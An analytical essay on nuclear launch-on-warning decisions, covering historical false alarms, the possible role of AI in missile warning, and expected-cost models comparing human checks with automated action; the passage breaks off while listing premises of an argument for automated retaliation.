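By one estimate, the President has at most seven minutes to decide, after a briefing of about one minute, and for part of that time the radars may not yet have confirmed what the satellites detected. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the time at less than ten minutes, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* puts it at two or three at best.

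The codes confirm that the caller is the President, but not that the warning is true. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the launch time, the chosen option, the unlock codes and a second set of codes. The crews compare this second set with their own to check that the order is genuine, but nobody asks them to judge the warning.

The President may also get little advice during the conference, which could consist of only the President and one general. Advisers take part only if they join the call in time, and Blair writes that they then listen unless the President asks for their views. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, both in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries.

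A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. In Blair's timetable, which doesn't cover this case, the steps up to the end of the briefing take ten minutes, and those from the President's order to the crews' launch signals take another five. At that pace, the President would have no time to decide. To launch before impact, officers would have to shorten or skip steps.

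The first submarine missiles might also hit the people and equipment needed to make a decision. Hart and Goldwater warned in a 1980 Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that these missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts. In October 1979 a coastal radar misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took a call about the warning at four in the morning. He later wrote that it made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

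### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

A president who launches on warning acts on sensor data. The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means absorbing it, finding out what happened and retaliating with the forces that remain. Riding out protects against a false alarm better than any improvement in sensors can, because after half an hour it is clear whether warheads have exploded. Officials often call launch on warning "launch under attack", though some writers reserve that term for a launch on stronger evidence.

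The idea of firing missiles on warning of an attack grew out of a worry that Soviet submarine missiles might destroy American silos. A 1968 history by the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to this threat. The option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

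Missiles in silos are still the main reason to hurry. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, compared the three kinds of American nuclear force. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move to other bases if they have enough warning. Missiles in silos can only be fired or left in place. If an enemy attacked a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, so a president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure to launch quickly would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. Even then, Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy most of the American force, because it can't track the submarines well enough. In Blair's timetable, those submarines fire after the first Russian warheads have landed anyway.

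Chambers and colleagues nevertheless want to keep the option of prompt launch. Russian planners might be more hopeful about a first strike if they could be sure of hitting the missiles in their silos. While the option exists, they have to worry that an American president, with minutes to decide, might fire hundreds of warheads. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always wait, and that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on the option. They also note a weakness in the case for waiting, since submarines are useful only if an order can reach them. A president who expected to be killed or cut off might feel pressed to act, even if the submarines were safe.

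In *Loose cannons* (2020), Blair argued for giving up launch on warning and building a command system sturdy enough to work after an attack. Chambers and colleagues also want a sturdier command system, and building one would remove one of their better reasons for launching quickly. The remaining reason to keep the option of launching on warning is the extra doubt it creates in Moscow. The value of that doubt is hard to measure when submarines already make retaliation very likely, and creating it requires the United States to keep a procedure in which a mistake would be irreversible. The case for the option would be stronger if submarines became easy to find, which two former American officials discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a possible future effect of AI.

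### Russia and China

Russia publishes much less about its procedures. It keeps land-based missiles ready to fire and has satellites and radars to warn of an attack. Its published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The doctrine therefore allows launch on warning but does not require it. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a communications briefcase, and outsiders disagree about whether the president could order a launch alone. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders.

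China long planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, and it kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces describe a move towards what Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike", with warning satellites, large radars and at least 300 new silos. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, would decide whether to launch, but China has not said how the commission's members would confer or how long they would have.

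### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

False indications were routine in the American warning system. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 conferences about sensor readings or equipment changes that involved no threat, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Four cases went to the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had ever convened the last level, the missile attack conference, which included the President.

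On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning computers, which passed it automatically to other command posts. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that engineers were testing the computers with the scenario software when it crossed into the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The false attack was convincing because its designers made it to look real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos.

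Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. But according to a headline over later declassified records at the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The two versions are hard to reconcile, and Brown was defending his own department's system.

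Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, but the President was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces raised their alert level, whereas Kimball (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

The alarms of 1980 came from a different fault. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them an attack message that listed zero missiles. A 46-cent chip in a machine that prepared these messages began to replace some zeros with twos. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Six minutes after the first alarm, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 missiles as having already landed, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

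Officers suspected an error from the start. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers changed without any pattern, and different command posts had different figures. NORAD's own screens were clear because the fault was in the machine that sent messages out, and staff there had no display of the outgoing messages. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. Because the procedure for such a conference required preparations for take-off, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to find the fault, the same thing happened and bomber crews again started their engines.

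A false alarm may have nearly reached President Carter, according to a second-hand account by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with news of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

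In their official assessment, Hart and Goldwater denied that the false alarms of June 1980 had brought the country anywhere near nuclear war. They were more worried that crews sorting out false data might mishandle a real attack that followed.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said he had thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he had not trusted the new system, and ground radars had found nothing, but he admitted he had not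 been sure. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and the political leadership, who could have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that no launch decision could have rested on a single warning system. Although this is a government's account of its own safety, it is a good reason to be cautious about saying that Petrov alone prevented a war.

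In January 1995, a real rocket set off a false warning of attack in Russia. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the large research rocket from Andøya, off Norway, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews it resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly carrying a single warhead meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some analysts suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode.

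### What stopped the alarms

People often cite these cases as proof that human judgment has repeatedly prevented nuclear war. The claim fits 1983 best. Petrov had one automated assessment to judge, and he rejected it partly by considering something outside the data, which was how a sensible attacker would act. But his reasoning would have been dangerous if an attack had begun with just one missile, as Russian officers feared in 1995.

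In 1979 and 1980, people judged well because they could compare the false display with satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Without that data, the same officers would have had only a few minutes to judge a display that showed a missile attack. If Gates's account is true, Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation until the other sensors contradicted the warning. Brown credited the duplicate warning paths as well as the people.

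The Norwegian rocket supports the claim least. The radars tracked it correctly, but people misidentified it. Their contribution was to wait for more radar data, which showed their mistake.

It also helped that nobody could launch without several further steps, and that none of the four alarms came during a direct military confrontation. Officers are supposed to consider the international situation when they judge a warning, which makes a false alarm easier to dismiss in calm times and harder to dismiss in a crisis. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that the American alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. Such a coincidence was plausible, because in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise,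 and the predicted path of one was unusual enough to cause a separate threat assessment conference.

Chambers and colleagues find the record reassuring because American officers recognised every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision. They also consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely. But the record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If each of four serious false alarms had a one-in-twenty chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would still be 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Anyone who studies these alarms also lives in a world where none of them led to nuclear war, so they would see a clean record however great the danger had been.

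The record is also incomplete. A third alarm from the same period, on 28 May 1980, was not made public until 2012, and before June 1980 NORAD did not count false messages from its own equipment. Worse cases may still be secret. On the other hand, the well-known cases may make the danger look greater than it was, because historians write about the frightening alarms rather than the thousands of routine conferences.

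### Where automation enters and where AI would

Computers already do most of the work on a missile warning before a person sees it. Software combines satellite and radar readings, predicts where missiles will land, displays the results and sends the messages. Even in 1981, NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

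NORAD responded to the false alarms by adding both automatic and human checks. Software now checked each outgoing message against the original data, and line tests no longer looked like attack messages. NORAD's commander had to approve every warning before it went out. The Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. These measures don't cover every kind of message-handling mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

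Most current proposals would use AI to help assess warnings of attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Pentagon plans for software that links satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other proposals would compare a launch's infrared signature with those of past missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, argues in a ChinaTalk discussion that AI should be used throughout the warning system as long as the President still decides whether to launch.

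Such programs might have helped with some of the four false alarms but not others. A program that looked for broken equipment might have detected the faulty chip in 1980, although a simple rule comparing the message with the sensor data would have detected it too. A program that matched attack signatures might have made things worse in 1979, because the false data closely imitated a real attack. The 1983 alarm came from sunlight in a rare alignment, which may not appear in the data of a program trained on past launches. In 1995 the missing information was in a letter from Norway. Software that matched launch notices with radar tracks might well have helped if someone had given it the letter.

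AI could save less time than its supporters hope. In Blair's timetable, connecting the President and his advisers by phone takes up to five of the first ten minutes, and better data analysis would not speed that up. Chambers and colleagues recommend more practice for advisers and better communications, which seem more likely to save that time.

### How advice shapes a human decision

A president could keep sole authority over a launch and still have little influence on the decision. Suppose a program combines all the sensor data and reports a 95 per cent probability of attack. A general has a minute to brief the president and can't explain how the program reached that figure. The president is free to reject it but has no other evidence to weigh against it, and most of the listed options are strikes that planners prepared years earlier. Chambers and colleagues warn against any procedure that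 pushes a president to decide. A display that listed waiting alongside the strike options, and showed which forces would survive the wait, would leave the president freer to choose.

Earlier choices also determine what information reaches the President. Hart and Goldwater described how hard it was to make the satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with harmless events. Someone has to set that sensitivity in advance. A program that removes false tracks may also remove a real one, and nobody can overrule the program if the missile never appears on the screen.

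A combined assessment can hide the signs that people used to spot past errors. In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because the command posts had different numbers. Software that gives everyone the same picture would have removed those differences. Such software could also weaken the two-sensor rule without anyone deciding to drop it. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could make both appear to confirm an attack, and the officers would count them as two independent sources. To catch that error, a crew would need to see each sensor's readings separately, have enough practice to understand them, and have time to look.

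## The expected costs of delegating each decision

Giving an officer more time to check a warning helps only if the extra checking prevents more harm than the delay causes. That depends on how likely the warning is to be real and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Both people and machines can act on a false alarm, or miss a real attack by failing to recognise it or acting too late. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers, not measurements of any real weapon.

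### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *B* the harm averted by acting on a real warning, and *C* the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting then has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it makes sense to act when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Rearranging gives the action threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost:

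*p*∗ = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. If a mistaken shot does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Suppose a missile would kill 100 sailors and an interceptor stops four missiles in five. Firing at a real missile then saves 80 lives on average, so *B* = 80. Over open sea, perhaps one mistaken shot in a thousand would hit an airliner with 150 people aboard, which makes *C* = 0.15. The threshold is 0.15/80.15, or about 0.2 per cent, so the ship should fire even at an object that is almost certainly not a missile. In busy airspace, one mistaken shot in ten might hit such an airliner, which raises *C* to 15 and the threshold to about 16 per cent.

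For a nuclear launch, *B* is easy to get wrong. An interceptor destroys the missile that threatens the ship, but firing an intercontinental missile does nothing to stop the warheads already on their way. *B* is only what a prompt launch saves compared with waiting and retaliating later, for instance by destroying enemy missiles that would have come in a second wave. Say that this is 1 million lives, and that a war started by mistake would kill 100 million people. The threshold is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If submarines could do later whatever the silo missiles could do now, *B* would be zero, and no warning would justify a launch, however certain it was. (Deterrence might count as a further benefit, but it would come from having the policy, not from carrying out the launch.)

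Doctors use the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Interception is like treating malaria, and nuclear launch is like giving chemotherapy. The case for launching is weaker than the case for chemotherapy, though, because chemotherapy attacks the tumour, while a launch does not stop missiles already in flight.

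Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the decision-maker give extra weight to harm caused by the treatment. A navy could likewise give extra weight to the deaths it causes by mistake. If it counted each of those deaths as heavily as five deaths it failed to prevent, the threshold would rise from 16 to 48 per cent in busy airspace but would still be under 1 per cent over open sea. Some objections to letting machines kill do not depend on outcomes, so no weighting can represent them.

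### From a signal to a probability

A sensor does not supply *p* directly. It gives a signal that is more common during an attack than at other times, and Bayes' rule turns the signal into a probability:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the signal is during an attack than when there is none. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this reasoning to American warning sensors, which can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening.

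Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000 before any signal arrives. A sensor then gives a signal that is 1,000 times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't. This raises the odds of an attack from about 1:100,000 to about 1:100, so *p* is about 1 per cent.

| Decision | *B* | *C* | Action threshold | Is a *p* of 1% enough? | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
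| Interception, open sea | 80 | 0.15 | 0.2% | Yes | about 190 |
| Interception, busy airspace | 80 | 15 | 16% | No | about 19,000 |
| Nuclear launch | 1 million | 100 million | 99% | No | about 10 million |

A ship that fires whenever *p* is 1 per cent will fire at about 99 harmless objects for every missile. Over open sea, firing still saves lives, because the 99 mistakes kill about 15 people on average and the one correct shot saves 80. But it also uses 100 interceptors. A captain who has only a few dozen has to include the risk of having none left for the next real missile in *C*, which raises the threshold.

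For interception, data from past operations can replace the invented starting odds. The Defense Science Board's counts for Iraq, nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, imply that roughly 1 object in 4,600 was a missile. If a missile were 1,000 times more likely than an aircraft to produce a given signal, that signal would give a *p* of about 18 per cent, just above the busy-airspace threshold. The formula would then favour firing, although more than four in five such shots would be at friendly aircraft. If a missile were 10,000 times more likely to produce the signal, *p* would be about 69 per cent. Sorties are only a rough stand-in for the objects a radar detects, but better identification would clearly have been very valuable.

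The starting odds also change with events. If a crisis raises the chance of a nuclear attack to 1 in 1,000, the signal that gave a *p* of 1 per cent in calm times gives 50 per cent. This reasoning is sound if the officers count the crisis only once and do not exaggerate it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), drawing on Bruce Blair's research, describes a cruder procedure that NORAD once used. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three could justify a high-confidence warning. During a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce such a warning. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

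*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models the warnings before Pearl Harbor, acknowledges that such a model cannot assess the accuracy of its input. Its treatment of costs is also useful, because the response to a warning can be much less drastic than an attack. Sending bombers to other airfields does little harm if the alarm is false, so a low *p* can justify it. The harm is greater if the other side sees the bombers move and concludes that an attack is coming. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) names nuclear force alerting as one of two generally neglected areas of risk reduction.

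### When a human check pays

Suppose a machine has raised a warning. A commander can let it act on its own or require a person to approve first. Let *v* be the share of false alarms that the person catches, *w* the share of real attacks for which the person wrongly vetoes a response, and *d* the share of the benefit lost to delay when the person approves.

Automatic action has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. With the check, a real warning produces a benefit only if the person approves it, and then only the part that survives the delay. A false one does harm only if the person fails to catch it. The expected value is therefore

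*pB*(1 − *w*)(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*C*(1 − *v*)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the check pays when

(1 − *p*)*Cv* > *pB*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*d*]

The left side is the harm the person prevents by catching false alarms. The right side is the benefit lost to wrong vetoes and delay. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect faults. The test requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability of a fault.

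In the table, a person catches half of the false alarms (*v* = 0.5) and wrongly vetoes one real attack in twenty (*w* = 0.05). Delay destroys 30 per cent of the benefit (*d* = 0.3) except in the second row. The gains and losses are in lives per warning.

| Situation | *p* | Gain from the check | Loss from the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 1% | 0.07 | 0.27 | Machine alone |
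| Open sea with a radar aircraft overhead, *d* = 0.01 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.05 | Human check |
| Busy airspace | 20% | 6.0 | 5.4 | Human check |
| Busy airspace during a missile salvo | 50% | 3.8 | 13.4 | Machine alone |
| Nuclear launch | 50% | 25 million | 0.17 million | Human check |
| Nuclear launch | 99% | 0.5 million | 0.33 million | Human check |

Whether a human check is worthwhile for interception depends heavily on circumstances. It is worthwhile if a radar aircraft gives the ship a few more minutes, but not against a salvo. In busy airspace at 20 per cent, the check is no longer worthwhile if the person catches 40 per cent of the false alarms instead of 50. No general rule about human approval fits all these cases, and applying the inequality to a real crew requires measurements of how often people catch a machine's errors.

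For a launch, a check is worthwhile even under much worse assumptions. Even if it eliminated the whole benefit of launching promptly, it would still be worthwhile at a *p* of 50 per cent if the person caught more than one false alarm in a hundred. This conclusion depends on *B* being small. If a prompt launch were expected to save 50 million lives, the threshold would be 67 per cent and, with the other inputs unchanged, the check would no longer be worthwhile once *p* passed 75 per cent. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's nuclear forces, including any vulnerable silo missiles.

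In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) also concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The inequality supports him on any plausible numbers for a country with secure submarines. But the inequality only compares a launch checked by a person with an automatic one, and leaves out the choice of not launching. At a *p* of 1 per cent, a person who catches half of the false alarms saves about 50 million lives on average compared with automatic launch. The false alarms that the person misses still cause about 50 million deaths on average, all of which the country would avoid by waiting.

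With the table's inputs, launching after a human check is the best of the three options only when *p* is between about 98.7 and 99.3 per cent. Below that range it is better not to launch, and above it it is better to launch without a check, because the delay would do more expected harm than the check prevents. A check might do better if the person used the time to get new evidence, such as a radar reading, because *p* would then change. Still, the argument for keeping a person in the loop is much stronger than the argument for launch on warning with a person in the loop, and officials who defend current practice often treat the two as the same.

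### Small risks over many alarms

A system that handles one alarm well may still be too dangerous if it has to handle hundreds. If each alarm has a chance *q* of causing a disaster, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* alarms is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1 per cent, the risk is about 9.5 per cent over 100 alarms and about 63 per cent over 1,000. To keep the total below 1 per cent over 100 alarms, the risk per alarm must be no more than about one in ten thousand.

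For the same reason, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has written on the risk of nuclear deterrence failing, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without specifying a period of time. An annual risk of 1 per cent sounds tolerable to some people but comes to about 40 per cent over 50 years. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, provided it does not decrease. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the cumulative risk never rises above about 18 per cent.

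Air defences have many more chances to make an error than nuclear launch systems do. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in Iraq had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. With two million observations and an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of errors would be two, the same as the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down.

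Real alarms are neither equal nor fully independent. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused two false alarms three days apart. Engineers then changed the system, which made a third alarm from that source less likely. Interception errors can do terrible harm, but an army survives them and can learn from them by correcting its software. After a mistaken nuclear launch, there might be little chance to use what anyone had learned.

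### Models of accidental nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues used real data to try to estimate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, in which Russia or the United States launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together to produce a failure. For each type of false alarm, it multiplies the number per year by the chance that the alarm reaches the country's leaders and the chance that they then launch. It adds up the results for both countries and converts the total rate *r* into an annual probability, 1 − e⁻ʳ.

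Since nobody knows most of the inputs, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different draws.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis and a few lesser scares in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Low-level alarms in each country | 43–255 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
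| Threat assessment conferences in each country | 0 or 2 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false warning in calm times | 0–100%, about a third on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance during a crisis | 0–100%, half on average | No cases |

The last two rows strongly affect the results but are based on almost no evidence. Barrett and colleagues first assumed that every probability of launch was equally likely. They then found one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching on a false warning, Yeltsin's in 1995. Because he did not launch, the average probability of launch in calm times fell from a half to a third. This is a standard way to handle missing data, but few people who study nuclear decisions would expect a president to launch on one in three serious false warnings in calm times.

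In the model, the danger also rises as decision time shrinks, because more false alarms are still unresolved when leaders must decide. The model assumes that officers need a few minutes on average to recognise a low-level alarm as false, and that the chance of an alarm still being unresolved after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average. With *m* at 3.5 minutes, about 1 per cent of alarms are unresolved after 15 minutes, the model's central figure for the decision time American leaders have when facing land-based missiles. For submarine missiles during a crisis, the central figure is a little over 3 minutes, which leaves about 40 per cent unresolved.

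In the base case, the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war has a median of 0.9 per cent and a mean of 2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of results range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half of the risk comes from calm periods, because they last much longer than crises. If leaders would never believe a false warning during calm periods, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the range becomes 0.001 to 5 per cent.

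These ranges are too wide to settle much. Over 50 years, an annual risk of 0.02 per cent comes to about 1 per cent, and one of 7 per cent comes to about 97 per cent. History does not narrow the ranges much, since 37 years without such a war would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an average annual risk above 8 per cent. Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 per cent a year is close to the base-case median but supports it only weakly, because his figure covered nuclear war from every cause and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probabilities from him.

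Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their alarm data were already three decades old in 2013, because NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. They suspect that their crisis estimate is too high because it relies mostly on the Cold War, but they also acknowledge that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. It also treats most inputs as unrelated. They advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and overall trends.

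The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. Two measures would lower the base-case median of 0.9 per cent without a better sensor or a better program. It would fall to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to recognise a false alarm. It would fall to 0.5 per cent if each country lowered its alert level half of the time without the other being able to tell when.

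The model does not include AI, but its structure shows where AI would have an effect. If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, the unresolved share in the submarine case above would fall from 40 to about 16 per cent. The gain would disappear if leaders trusted the software so much that they became two and a half times as likely to launch on the alarms that remained unresolved.

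Later work has considered more ways a nuclear war could start but has not produced an agreed estimate of the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 interrelated scenarios, including deliberate first strikes and several types of false alarm. A RAND report on misinterpreted warnings found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

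### Unknown odds, faked signals and shared errors

The formula is often useful even when the experts' ranges for *p* are this wide. If *p* is somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, the ship on the open sea should fire, the battery in busy airspace should hold fire, and no president should launch. The method fails only when the range includes the threshold. If *p* might be anything from 1 to 30 per cent, the battery's crew can't use the method to decide whether to fire and needs better identification.

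A harder problem is that nobody can test whether a machine's 99 per cent estimate of a nuclear attack is accurate. To reach the launch threshold from starting odds of 1 in 100,000, the signal must be about 10 million times more likely during an attack than without one, so it can appear in no more than about one in 10 million cases where there is no attack. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so testers would need 30 million clean trials. At 255 alarms a year, the highest count in the American data, that would take more than 100,000 years. Simulated alarms are quicker, but they cover only the faults their designers thought of. An interception system can build up a record of real cases because it detects aircraft all day.

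Adversaries undermine the starting odds in a different way, because they can choose when to create a false signal. An enemy might send cheap decoys to make a ship waste its interceptors. If such decoys made false signals ten times as common, the 1,000-to-1 signal in the earlier example would become a 100-to-1 signal, *p* would fall to 0.1 per cent, and the ship on the open sea should no longer fire. But an enemy who knew this could send a real missile that looked like a decoy. A commander can vary the rule or look for features that are expensive to fake, and has to keep revising the estimate as the enemy adapts.

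In the nuclear case, a third party might want to provoke a war between two others. Barrett and colleagues include nuclear terrorism in their model and find that it adds little to the risk. However, they assume that terrorists would not deliberately strike during a crisis, and they admit that the model may underestimate an intelligent adversary. The possibility of a forged signal is a reason to set the launch threshold higher still, because a signal that someone could forge is weaker evidence of an attack than its technical error rate suggests.

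Correlated errors can distort the calculation even more. If two independent sensors each give a signal that is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, *p* rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 91 per cent. But if a shared fault makes both sensors falsely report an attack on one occasion in 10,000, the same signals raise *p* to only about 9 per cent, and adding more sensors that share the fault barely changes it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) notes that Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, gave the same warning in 1987.

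*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* contends that an AI assigned to combine all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test scenario for a real attack. This claim is probably too strong. A program connected directly to the satellites and radars could have noticed, as the officers did, that these sensors showed no attack, but one that read only the contaminated computer's output would have made the mistake. The program's data source therefore matters more than whether it uses AI. The data source matters for a human check too, because if the person sees only what the program reports, *v* may be close to zero for the errors that matter most.

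Different machines can also make the same error. If a navy installs one recognition program on 50 ships, all of them may misidentify the same unusual aircraft, whereas 50 crews would probably differ more. Crews can share errors too, as in 2003, when Patriot operators at several sites expected missiles and saw them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an extreme case in which several countries automate their defences and one error sets off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for people to step in. *C* would then depend on the other side's machines as well as on one's own. An automatic strike on the supposed attacker would give those machines much more to react to than an interceptor that falls into the sea.

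Average costs are a better guide for a navy that will face many missiles than for a country that will face at most one nuclear war. Some people would instead follow a rule to avoid the worst outcome. For a country with secure submarines, that rule gives the same answer, because launching cannot stop the warheads of a real attack, and not launching on a false alarm avoids a war.

There may also be no sensible upper limit to *C*. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which studies the distribution of deaths in past wars, finds that a test based on likelihood ratios can minimise the risk if the detection system indicates an upper limit to the coming deaths. No warning sensor can indicate such a limit for a nuclear war, which Barrett and colleagues note could reduce food production for years. Increasing *C* from 100 million to 5 billion deaths raises the threshold from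 99 to 99.98 per cent, so uncertainty about how bad a nuclear war would be strengthens the case for waiting. A leader who believed that only an immediate launch could prevent an equally deadly second strike would set *B* equal to *C*. The threshold would then drop to 50 per cent, and the decision would depend on whether that belief was true.

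## Automated nuclear retaliation and the argument from deterrence

The threat to launch nuclear missiles is useful mainly for deterring war. A few strategists conclude that a machine should be ready to retaliate by itself, because that would make retaliation more certain. Such a policy would run for years, so the odds that a single warning is real are not enough to judge their argument.

The argument has four premises:

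1. An enemy holds back only if it expects retaliation.
2. A first strike could kill the people who would order the retaliation, or arrive before they could decide.
3. A machine can be harder to kill than a president, and it doesn't lose its nerve.
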